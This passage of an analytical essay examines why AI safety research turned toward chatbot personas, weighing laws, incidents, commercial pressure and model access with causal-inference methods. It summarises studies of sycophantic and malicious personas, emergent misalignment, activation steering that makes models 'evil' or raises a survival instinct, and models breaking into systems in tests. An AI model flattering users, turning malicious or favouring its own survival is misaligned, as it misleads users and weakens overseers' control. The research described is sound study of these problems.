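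| New York's second companion law | Signed October 28, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Check users' ages | No flattery, personal opinions, or claims of human emotion or a relationship with minors |

The two laws in force in the United States require little that would involve a persona researcher. A company could satisfy New York's first law, as the law firm Davis Polk describes it, with a notice, a timer and a program that recognizes suicidal messages and refers people to a crisis line. California's SB 243 also requires reports and a content filter. *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee, shows that the July 2025 version of the bill would also have required regular independent audits and reasonable steps against features that encourage people to use a chatbot more. The final law includes neither requirement.

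China's rules go further because they cover emotional attachment itself. Companies may not design their services to replace real social contact or to control users psychologically, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They must also submit a safety assessment before launch. But the rules exempt work assistants and question-answering services. The largest fine is about $30,000, though regulators can also shut a service down. Just Security, an online law journal, contrasts China's rules with American state laws, which focus on children and suicide prevention, and recommends treating emotional dependency as a risk at any age.

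New York's second law affects the Assistant most directly. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features, including replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, even if the user asked for it, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings that go beyond a direct reply. The law covers ordinary conversational AI as well as products sold as companions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

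To comply with such a law, a company will need to control the character that its model plays with minors and know whether that character lasts through a long conversation, not just display a notice at the top of the screen. It will also have to decide what counts as flattery, which the law doesn't define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, Claude is trained to disagree with views it finds unethical, which might count as expressing a personal opinion. These problems could well lead companies to pay for persona research from 2027 onward, but they can't explain research that already exists.

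### What came first

New York lawmakers passed their first law on AI companions on May 8, 2025, according to WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). By then janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues had already published the theory, Anthropic had trained Claude 3's character, and Betley's team had reported emergent misalignment. OpenAI had started rolling back GPT-4o only ten days earlier, so that episode can't have had much to do with the law. The rules that do restrict a chatbot's character all date from 2026, the year after OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature.

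Garcia's lawsuit fits the dates better, since she filed it in October 2024, only weeks before Betley's team noticed that its insecure-code model had turned malicious. But the discovery grew out of one of the team's own failed experiments.

For sycophancy, much of the influence ran from research to law. Committee staff analyzing SB 243 called sycophancy the chief concern about these chatbots and cited both Sharma's paper and the story of Pedro. A year later, the same committee's analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, *SB 1119* (2026), relied on a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. In New York, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez says she used the latest research on AI companions and young people to develop the second companion law.

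Incidents made the issue urgent for lawmakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* attributes their interest to a series of high-profile incidents and lawsuits, and bereaved parents testified before state legislatures and the US Senate. The 2026 committee analysis also describes the risks of sycophancy, from fueling anger to urging impulsive action, in nearly the same words that OpenAI had used about its failed update. Legislators thus learned which risks to worry about partly from researchers and partly from OpenAI's own admission.

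### The reply that companies act in anticipation

Companies prepare for laws before they take effect, so comparing dates may underestimate the influence of law. In a statement included in the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, Gonzalez said companies were already changing their policies when New York's first law came into force. Character.AI banned open-ended chats with minors before any court or legislature had ordered such a ban. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, the month before California's governor signed Adam's Law.

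OpenAI has also tried to influence the rules it expects to face. In early 2026 it joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other advocates objected to the measure and the process, but lawmakers built on its framework in Adam's Law. OpenAI publicly supported that law on the day it was signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Since OpenAI helped propose the earlier measure, it was plainly thinking about such rules before the law was signed.

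Still, companies needed some reason to anticipate such trouble. A farsighted lawyer might have found one in March 2023, when a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but the first prominent American lawsuit was 19 months away. Anthropic published its account of Claude 3's character four months before that lawsuit, and janus and Andreas wrote before Bing Chat existed. Anticipation also can't explain why Truthful AI or the Center on Long-Term Risk studied personas, since neither had a chatbot that could get it sued.

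The reply is more plausible for company research since late 2024, where we can check whether the topics match the legal risk. We would expect a company worried about being sued over suicidal or deluded users to study how its model treats vulnerable people in long conversations. Lu and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, studied this. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance also matches the legal risk, but Wang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment matches it much less well.

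Preparing for a law can also look like ordinary care for users. In July 2025 the California committee's staff noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect users at risk of self-harm and refer them to help. The companies might have built these because they expected a law, feared lawsuits, or didn't want their users to die. Attributing such a system to an expected law requires evidence that the people who built it were thinking about the law.

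### Steps in one chain

Incidents often have commercial causes. OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's rewards to help make the model's personality more appealing, and released the result because users in the trial liked it. The Stanford study found that people trust sycophantic AI more and want to use it more, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem. Microsoft released Bing Chat during a race with Google. Grok is a less clear case, since xAI's instructions to be unafraid of giving offense may have reflected its owner's taste as much as demand.

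Laws are often responses to incidents. The analysis of SB 243 discusses the GPT-4o rollback and Setzer's death, and California lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. If commercial pressure produced the incidents, the incidents produced the laws, and the laws then lead companies to fund research on character, incidents and laws would be steps through which commercial pressure had its effect rather than independent causes. Adding up separate shares for all three would then count the same influence several times.

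But commercial pressure didn't make each of these events inevitable. Other companies also wanted likable chatbots in April 2025, and OpenAI's own testers had noticed that something was wrong. If its managers had listened to them, the company would have been under the same pressure to please users, but it would have had no rollback to explain, and personality problems might not have become a reason to block a launch that year.

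## Why dates and paper counts cannot separate the causes

In August 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding, measuring and changing character traits inside a language model. Any of the four explanations for the turn toward personas could explain why this work was done, and many other papers are just as hard to assign to a single cause.

### A paper that every explanation can claim

To find a persona vector, the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, researchers need only the trait's name and a short description. From these, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one meant to bring out the trait and one meant to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of instruction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the rest of the calculation, which in simplified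 form is:

v = (average activity in answers that show the trait) − (average activity in answers that suppress it)

h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's activity at one layer while it writes, and α sets the strength of the trait. With a vector representing evil, an α of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, and an α of 2.5 makes the model write extreme and harmful content with apparent enthusiasm. A negative α weakens the trait.

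Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes training two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on data that gave them bad traits. Even training on wrong answers to math problems could make a model evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reversed the change but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better, because fitting the data then didn't require changing the model's parameters in that direction. This preserved the model's character with little or no loss on a standard test of knowledge.

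The team could also use the vectors to predict which training data would cause problems. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, they used the vectors to find examples that made a model more sycophantic when it was trained on them. Some requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, which few people would have guessed from reading them.

Anthropic treats making up facts as a character trait rather than an error, which could be evidence that changed beliefs drove the shift. Supporters of the access explanation can reply that the team used models anyone can download and based its datasets on emergent misalignment. The company also sells a chatbot and admits that shaping its character is "more of an art than a science", so a tool for screening training data has obvious commercial value. Lambert suspects that, for the industry, character training is more about appealing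 to users than about safety. Anthropic also introduces the work with Sydney and MechaHitler, which fits the incident explanation.

Knowing who did the work doesn't show why they did it either. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to try safety research under the company's mentors, led the project. When Anthropic announced the program, it planned for the first fellows to start in mid-March 2025 and hoped each would produce a paper within six months. Under Anthropic's terms for 2026, fellows will mostly use open models and public services, on projects that match the company's research priorities. If similar terms applied in 2025, the fellows may have chosen Qwen and Llama because of them. The paper could look the same whether the fellows chose the topic because they thought personas were important, because a mentor suggested it, or because they could finish it by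 September.

### One model, four supposed causes

Better chatbots may have changed beliefs, sales, experiments and the number of incidents at once. For example, Betley's team made its discovery in GPT-4o, the model that users fought to keep and whose flattery led to the rollback.

Because chatbots improved, we would expect persona papers, subscriptions, complaints and changed minds to increase together after 2024, even if only one of the last three influenced the papers. Chatbot quality is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed causes and their supposed effect.

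The usual remedy is to compare cases in which the confounder is the same. But we have to know which factors are confounders, and this depends on what causes what. The previous sections suggest the following causal diagram:

- Better chatbots changed researchers' beliefs, increased sales, led to more incidents and made experiments on character more rewarding.
- Commercial pressure contributed to incidents, which led to lawsuits and laws.
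- Access to models made experiments possible, and their results changed beliefs.
- Beliefs, experimental results, commercial pressure, incidents and laws each led some people to study personas.
- Commercial pressure and fear of lawsuits influenced which finished studies companies published.

Some of these arrows are well documented and others are guesses. If the diagram is roughly right, the factors to hold fixed depend on which effect we want to measure.

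| Effect on persona research | Hold fixed | Do not hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Quality of chatbots | Incidents, lawsuits and laws that the pressure led to |
| Incidents | Quality of chatbots; earlier commercial pressure | Lawsuits and laws that followed the incidents |
| Access to models | Quality of chatbots; commercial pressure; earlier beliefs | Experiments that access made possible, and beliefs they changed |
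| Changed beliefs | Quality of chatbots; experiments seen before the change of mind | Experiments that researchers ran because of the new belief |

The last column lists mediators, the steps through which a cause works. Suppose commercial pressure affected research only by producing incidents. If we compared years with the same number of incidents, the pressure would seem to have no effect, even though there would have been fewer incidents and less research without it. But to measure the effect of incidents, we have to hold earlier commercial pressure fixed, because it may have led to both incidents and research. We therefore can't measure all four effects with a single set of adjustments.

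VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, recommends holding fixed whatever causes the supposed cause, the outcome or both. He makes an exception for anything that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, since holding it fixed can make any remaining bias worse. Where we can't measure a common cause, he suggests using a stand-in, which for chatbot quality might be scores on standard tests. But a stand-in usually reduces the bias without removing it, and sometimes doesn't help at all. Test scores would probably miss some relevant qualities, such as how easily people grow attached to a chatbot.

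VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, also warns that statistics alone generally can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator, and that one factor can be both. In his example, people with a high body mass index may find it harder to exercise, but exercise also changes their body mass index. If a study of exercise and heart disease measures exercise and body mass index at the same time, researchers can't tell whether body mass index is a confounder or a mediator. If they measure it a year before the exercise, it is more reasonable to treat it as a confounder.

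Beliefs and experiments also affect each other. Someone who thinks the Assistant is a character may design an experiment to test this, and the result may strengthen or weaken that belief. To separate the two effects, we would need to know what the same researchers believed before and after the main experiments, which we can't learn from a count of papers.

### When another cause was ready to take over

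Even holding the right things fixed wouldn't separate the causes if the research had more of them than it needed. OpenAI published its work on persona features in June 2025, less than two months before Anthropic published persona vectors. The methods differ, but both find patterns inside a model that control its character. If Anthropic's fellows had chosen another subject, other researchers would still have had a way to study personas by looking inside a model.

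The same problem arises within the persona vectors project. Without emergent misalignment, the fellows would not have had the idea for their datasets, but sycophancy and invented facts were already familiar problems. They could also still have cited Sydney if Grok had not made antisemitic posts. The paper might therefore have been similar if any one of these influences had been missing.

Dates can rule out some causes, since an event in September could not have prompted a paper published the month before. They can't show what would have happened without the earliest cause. They also can't show whether two teams reached similar results independently or because both had read the same preprint.

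### What companies leave unpublished

A count of papers includes only the studies that companies chose to release. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

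OpenAI has faced a similar accusation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, and that at least two employees had left over this.

Neither report is about persona research, but a study of how a chatbot turns manipulative would expose a weakness in a product. DeepMind published little on deliberately misaligned models in 2025. Its researchers may have had little interest in the subject, or its reviewers may have held papers back. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. They suggest the company may have been protecting its competitive position, but also that it had shifted from pure research toward its product, Gemini.

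An embargo also makes publication dates misleading. A company team could finish a study in January but not publish it until July. If a university group started later and published first, the company would seem to be following the university.

Selective publication can even create a pattern that didn't exist in the research as a whole. If a company completes 100 studies, of which 25 have both a safety motive and commercial value, 25 have only a safety motive, 25 have only commercial value and 25 have neither, then the two traits are unrelated. Suppose the company publishes the 75 studies that have at least one. Half of the 50 published studies with commercial value have a safety motive, compared with all 25 of those without commercial value. A reader who saw only the published papers would conclude that commercial value goes with a weaker interest in safety.

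Statisticians call publication a collider in this example because it has two causes. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the general rule that holding a common effect fixed can make independent factors look related. Studying only published papers holds publication fixed, so analyzing the same papers more carefully won't necessarily remove the problem.

### Older methods under a new name

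Researchers were using vectors to steer models' traits well before the term "persona vector" was in use. In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used nearly the same calculation as the later persona-vector work in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They gave Llama 2 pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the final answer letter, and averaged the difference in its internal activity. When they added the resulting sycophancy vector, the model agreed that eating only dessert at every meal was a great idea.

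Panickssery and colleagues called these "steering vectors" for "behaviors". Two of their seven behaviors, sycophancy and hallucination, became main traits in Anthropic's later study. Others, including survival instinct and corrigibility, came from older worries about AI agents. Adding the survival vector to the larger of two models raised the average probability of the answer showing a survival instinct from 35% to 63%. Researchers thus used the same technique under both ways of thinking about AI. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had used related methods two months earlier to study honesty, emotion and aversion to power.

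Anthropic's fellows renamed this work and extended it. They automated the search so that it could start from a description of almost any trait, and they used the vectors to prevent changes during training and to screen data. But the method was already about two years old, so it looks like a new subject in 2025 only if papers are counted by vocabulary rather than technique.

Researchers classify the same work differently. Lu and colleagues discuss persona vectors alongside research on role-play, while *VSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling models' behavior, places them closest to representation engineering. The word "persona" has also spread as researchers have adopted persona vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses them to audit open-weight models, including for traits that matter in a clinician. A similar audit in 2023 would probably have used the word "steering",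 so a search for persona papers could have missed it.

### Taking an invented count apart

Even perfect data would leave the reasons for the shift unclear. Suppose someone solved these classification and publication problems and obtained the following hypothetical counts of safety papers.

| Group | Papers in 2024 | Share on personas | Papers in 2026 | Share on personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 10% | 150 | 12% |
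| Outsiders | 270 | 1% | 850 | 8% |
| Everyone | 370 | 3.4% | 1,000 | 8.6% |

The overall share rises by 5.17 percentage points. Part of this rise could come from changes in what each group writes about, and part from changes in the proportion of papers each group writes. Demographers and economists separate the two with a Kitagawa decomposition. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, uses one to separate shifts between kinds of jobs from changes within them.

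Let w be a group's fraction of all papers in 2024 and r its share on personas that year. The symbol Δ means the change by 2026, and Σ means adding up the two groups:

change in overall share = Σ wΔr + Σ rΔw + Σ ΔwΔr

| Part of the change | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write about personas more often | 0.730 × 7 | +5.11 |
| Companies write about personas more often | 0.270 × 2 | +0.54 |
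| Outsiders write a larger fraction of all papers | (−0.120 × 10) + (0.120 × 1) | −1.08 |
| Both changes happen together | (−0.120 × 2) + (0.120 × 7) | +0.60 |
| Total | | +5.17 |

Nearly all of the rise came from researchers outside the companies devoting a larger share of their papers to personas. The growth of their group alone would have lowered the overall share, because in 2024 they wrote about personas much less often than companies did.

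Most of the change happened outside the companies, but commercial demand could still have contributed to it, because outside researchers may have been following the companies' work. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for papers from leading universities. If Anthropic studies personas because it sells a chatbot, and a graduate student then builds on its paper, commercial demand has influenced a paper in the outsiders' row, even if the student doesn't care about the product.

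The "changed choices" may not involve anyone changing their mind, either. Suppose the outsiders who published in 2024 write another 270 papers in 2026, still with 1% on personas, and newcomers write the other 580, with about 11% on personas. The persona share of all outsiders' papers still reaches 8%, although the share among those who published in 2024 hasn't changed.

AI safety has enough newcomers to make this a serious possibility. Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program need no doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Anthropic reports that more than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. Such newcomers may have entered the field because they were interested in personas, or started with personas because a mentor was working on the topic.

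Researchers also move between companies. Nolan reports estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind, and that a quarter of those who recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic. If Anthropic puts more of its effort into character than DeepMind does, its faster growth could raise the share of the companies' combined effort that goes to character, even if neither company changed its priorities.

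The boundary between the two groups is also unclear. Anthropic doesn't officially employ its fellows, but it pays them and its staff help choose their projects, so we could reasonably count the persona vectors paper in either row.

The result also depends on what papers call this kind of work. If outsiders had published 14 more papers in 2024 that did the same work under another name, their true share that year would have been about 6%, and most of their apparent rise to 8% would be a change of vocabulary.

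Dividing the authors into smaller groups, such as newcomers and established researchers at each institution, would address some of these objections, but it would not show why anyone chose the subject. Three researchers in the same group would each add one paper to its count, even if one turned to personas after reading about emergent misalignment, another because a grant was available, and the third after reading about Sewell Setzer's death.

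## Comparisons and natural experiments that could isolate a cause

An event that changed one possible cause for some researchers but not others could help show why they turned to personas. Economists call this a natural experiment if the researchers had no control over the event. They have used natural experiments to study why biomedical scientists change direction. Three of these studies cover access to research tools, funding, and whether a field's leaders keep rival ideas out.

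### How biomedical scientists change direction

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. The Cre-lox technique switches a gene on or off in a particular tissue, and the Onco technique gives mice genes that cause cancer. To share such a mouse, scientists had to pay a fee, report their progress to DuPont every year and grant it rights over later commercial uses. In July 1998 DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed on much easier terms for academics using Cre-lox mice, and a year later did the same for Onco mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research on these mice with research on mice the agreements didn't cover.

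Scientists who use an engineered mouse usually cite the article that first described it, so researchers can track use of each mouse through citations. After the agreements made access easier, many researchers and institutions cited the articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice for the first time. The new papers also had more keywords not previously linked to those mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Easier access therefore led to more research and to research on new subjects.

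DuPont and the NIH negotiated the agreements, but most mouse researchers had no part in the talks and didn't expect the result. The Onco agreement is a weaker test because some researchers had access to Onco mice years before it. According to a 2008 draft by Murray, Aghion and colleagues, the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit supplier of mice, announced in 1992 that he would provide Onco mice without a license.

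Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied what happens when a funder offers money for a particular topic. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumors in children. Unrelated limits on its budgets gave some applicants a better chance of winning than others with equally good proposals. Myers used these differences to isolate the effect of a grant. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

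Myers also estimated, based on who chose to apply, that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. A topic's closeness to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The dollar figure probably doesn't apply to AI safety, where some experiments are cheap and many researchers are too new to have a specialty.

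Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the physicist Max Planck's remark that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields, in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying while still active, with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more. The other scientists' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

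Outsiders mostly seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, not because those scientists controlled grants or journals. The standing of theorists who thought of AI as a maximizer could similarly have discouraged other approaches to AI safety. But the field has too few such theorists for a study like this one, and theorists who leave a subject usually choose to. If they leave because they have lost confidence in the old ideas, changed beliefs caused their departure, so it can't serve as an outside event for testing what changes beliefs.

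Azoulay and colleagues also took precautions that a study of persona research would need. They checked that the two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths, and they removed comparison subfields that overlapped with the affected ones. They looked at sudden deaths separately because a scientist who expects to die can arrange for a successor.

In the studies of mice and of scientists' deaths, much of the change came from people new to the subject, and Myers found that getting established scientists to change topics is expensive. If AI safety works the same way, a cause could have turned the field toward personas mostly by influencing what newcomers chose to study. Each design below should therefore count newcomers separately.

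### Six possible comparisons

Murray and Azoulay both used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the group that an event affected and subtracts the change in a similar group that it didn't affect. Most of the following designs use the same method.

| Event or difference | Comparison | Outcome to measure | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 | Companies and outside researchers, before and after | Share of safety papers on personas | Without the rollback, both shares would have changed equally |
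| Having a chatbot to sell | Companies and groups such as Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk | When each group took up personas, and how much of its work they became | The groups differ in no other way that affects their choice of topic |
| The opening, restriction or retirement of a model or fine-tuning service | Research on models whose availability stayed the same | Persona papers using each model, and how many authors are newcomers | Research on both kinds of model would otherwise have followed the same trend |
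| A law on companion chatbots | Places with and without such a law | Persona papers from each place | The law affects research only where it applies |
| A funder's decision on a proposal | Applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost | Their persona papers over the next few years | Applicants close to the cutoff are alike on average |
| Anthropic's stock-market listing, planned for November 2026 | OpenAI, which has put off its own listing | Staff and papers devoted to character | Without the listing, both companies would change equally |

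### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose someone sorted the safety papers from before and after the GPT-4o rollback and found these shares on personas.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6% | 14% | +8 points |
| Outside researchers | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

The estimated effect of the rollback on companies is:

(14 − 6) − (10 − 5) = 3 percentage points

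The outsiders' 5-point rise stands in for what would have happened at the companies without the rollback. We can't observe that directly, but we could check whether the two shares rose together in earlier years. The estimate also depends on whether we assume the companies' share would have risen by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The outsiders' share doubled. If the companies' share would also have doubled without the rollback, it would have reached 12%, and the estimated effect would be 2 points.

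The estimate is too low if outsiders copy companies. Suppose persona research was growing anyway and would have added 2 points to each group's share. The rollback added 6 more points at the companies and 3 more among outsiders, some of whom took up the topic after reading the companies' papers. The shares still reach 14% and 10%, and the estimate is still 3 points, but the true effect on companies was 6. Subtracting the outsiders' rise also subtracted the 3 points that the rollback had caused among them.

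Dependence on company grants can bias the estimate in either direction. If companies react to the rollback by paying outsiders to study personas, the estimate is too low for the same reason. If they instead bring the work in-house and cut their grants, the estimate can be too high. Suppose the general trend added 7 points to both groups' shares, the rollback added 1 point to the companies' share, and the loss of grants subtracted 2 points from the outsiders' share. The shares again reach 14% and 10%, but the true effect on companies is only 1 point. We can't tell from the four percentages which of these happened, so we would also need records of who funded the outsiders and whose work they followed.

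The 3-point estimate could also be due to chance. If the shares came from 100 company papers and 400 outside papers in each period, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to 12 points, so the data would be compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

The real rollback would be harder to study than this example. Everyone in the field heard about it, so there is no unaffected group to use as a comparison, and Betley's team had announced emergent misalignment only two months earlier. Comparing topics might work better than comparing institutions. If the rollback changed what people studied, papers on sycophancy and emotional reliance should have increased more than papers on models that turn malicious after narrow training. The increase should also have taken some months to appear. A jump in papers finished in early May 2025 would point to a different cause, because nobody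 could have planned and run a study that quickly.

### Groups with nothing to sell

Comparing companies with groups that have no chatbot could test the commercial explanation, but only if the groups are chosen without regard to whether they studied personas. Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk stand out because they studied personas, so a comparison that selects them for that reason would inevitably show that groups without products took up the subject too. A fairer study would list every safety group active in 2023 and record which ones later took up personas and which did not. The 2023 edition of the Shallow Review could provide much of the list.

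The two groups are also less separate from each other and from the companies than they look. Niels Warncke was a lead author of the emergent misalignment paper while he worked at the Center, and OpenAI gave Truthful AI free computing credits. This design is most likely to fail, though, because companies differ from nonprofits in too many other ways. They have more money and better models, and can see how millions of people use their chatbots. If they took up personas earlier, any of these differences could be the reason.

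Comparing companies would remove some of these differences. If demand from ordinary users drives work on character, a company with more such users should do more of it. In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million monthly users and Claude about 20 million, according to a table in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Yet Anthropic described its character training in 2024 and has published at least as much on personas as OpenAI. This is evidence against a simple version of the commercial view, but two companies are too few to settle the matter. Business customers may also care about an assistant's character.

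### Opening and closing access to GPT-4o

Researchers normally report which model they trained, so we can group their work by model, as Murray's study did by mouse strain. OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every paying developer in August 2024, while the rules for using open-weight models stayed the same. We could compare persona papers based on fine-tuning GPT-4o with those based on fine-tuning open-weight models. If access mattered, OpenAI's change should have brought in people who had never fine-tuned a model before.

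The comparison is complicated by the fact that Betley's team made its discovery in GPT-4o, which gave other researchers a new reason to train that model after the team published in February 2025. Papers begun between August 2024 and February 2025 would better isolate the effect of access, but there may be very few. Open-weight models also improved during those months, which could hide part of the effect.

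OpenAI's decision to close the service provides another test. The company notified developers on May 7, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and a notice dated the next day describes the platform as already closed to new users, so newcomers had little time to sign up. Existing customers keep their access until January 2027, so for eight months only they can use it to train models.

But people who were already fine-tuning models in May 2026 were probably more interested in such research than others. It would be better to compare those who signed up just before the closure with those who tried to just after, but only OpenAI has these records. Existing customers have also had months of warning, so some may run their experiments early. Their output would then rise before January and fall afterward, making the closure look more damaging than it was.

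The design is most likely to fail because researchers have alternatives. In February 2026 the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, told current customers of Microsoft's AI platform that they could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o there. This is much like the Jackson Laboratory's early offer of Onco mice. Other researchers can switch to open-weight models, which distorts the comparison. Suppose there are 20 persona papers a year on GPT-4o and 20 on open models, and the closure shifts five of the GPT-4o papers to open models. The counts become 15 and 25, so difference-in-differences gives a loss of 10 papers, although the field still produces 40.

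Retiring a model from a product can separate the effect of its popularity from the effect of researchers' access to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but developers could still use it through the company's programming interface, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Researchers' interest in GPT-4o's character should have fallen after that date if they study it because the public is attached to it, but changed little if they study it because they can run experiments on it. However, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o by then, so the retirement changed the product very little. Researchers also tend to move on from old models, so we would have to compare GPT-4o with other models of about the same age.

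### Laws that cross borders

New York and California both have companion-chatbot laws, but comparing persona research there with research elsewhere probably wouldn't isolate the laws' effect, because companies sell the same chatbots in many places. A New York ban on models flattering teenagers may lead a researcher in London to study that flattery. If research increased equally everywhere, the estimated effect of the laws would be zero, however large the true effect. California is also home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so research there could grow faster than in other states for reasons unrelated to its laws.

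A better test would compare companies by how much of their business a law covers. New York's second law, which restricts what chatbots may say to minors, exempts uses such as customer service. If the law influences research, a company with many teenage users should increase its work on flattery and on keeping a persona stable more than a company that sells only customer-service bots. This assumes that the two kinds of company would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is doubtful because makers of popular chatbots also face more lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies have known since at least October 2026 that the law was coming, so the baseline should come from before then.

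### Proposals that narrowly win or lose

Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and pays for those that get at least 70. Applicants who score 71 probably have much the same ability and interests as those who score 69. If those who score 71 later publish many more persona papers than those who score 69, the money is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Jacob and Lefgren used it in *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* to study NIH grant proposals submitted between 1980 and 2000. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over five years, probably because many losing applicants found money elsewhere.

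In AI safety too, the biggest problem for this design may be that rejected applicants can go ahead anyway. Someone whose persona project costs a few thousand dollars can find another funder or pay for it themselves, and the study would then underestimate how much the field depends on funding in general. The design also requires that reviewers don't adjust scores to lift a favored applicant above the funding cutoff. A small funder that decides by discussion may have no usable scores.

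Even a good comparison of funded and rejected applicants would explain only part of the shift. It would show whether money made their projects possible, but not why they were interested, because people who apply to a call for persona research already want to do it. Myers's other method, looking at who applies, comes closer to answering that question. If a funder added personas to its list of topics, we could see whether proposals came from people who had worked on something else.

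Anthropic could estimate how much a company influences the topics newcomers choose by comparing applicants its Fellows Program narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. It would check how many in each group were studying personas two years later. A large gap would suggest that working with the company's mentors leads people into the subject, but it wouldn't show why the mentors chose it.

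### Anthropic's stock-market listing

In October 2026, Anthropic made public its plans to list its shares, with trading possible as early as November, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A listing would bring in many new owners who want a return on their money. If commercial pressure drives research on character, the listing might change how much of this research Anthropic does and what kind. OpenAI is the obvious comparison because it sells similar products and has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

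But Anthropic came under this pressure gradually. The press reported in December 2025 that it had hired a law firm to prepare for a listing, and its prospectus was circulating among investors by the end of September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If Anthropic changed its research to attract investors, it may have done so months before the listing. Comparing the months just before and after the listing would then show little effect, even if the listing had mattered a great deal. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, so it may have been adjusting to investors' wishes at the same time.

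Other things also changed during those months. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, and its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for AI companies to slow down together, and AI models had broken into computer systems during tests. Any of these could have changed how much Anthropic spent on character research. Azoulay and colleagues could average out such coincidences across 452 deaths, but we can't, because the affected group here contains only one company.

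A listing may also change the pressure on Anthropic less than expected. According to International Business Times, a company controlled by the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. After a close reading of the prospectus, TheZvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. New shareholders can still sell if they dislike what the company does, which would lower the value of the founders' and employees' shares, but they can't outvote the founders.

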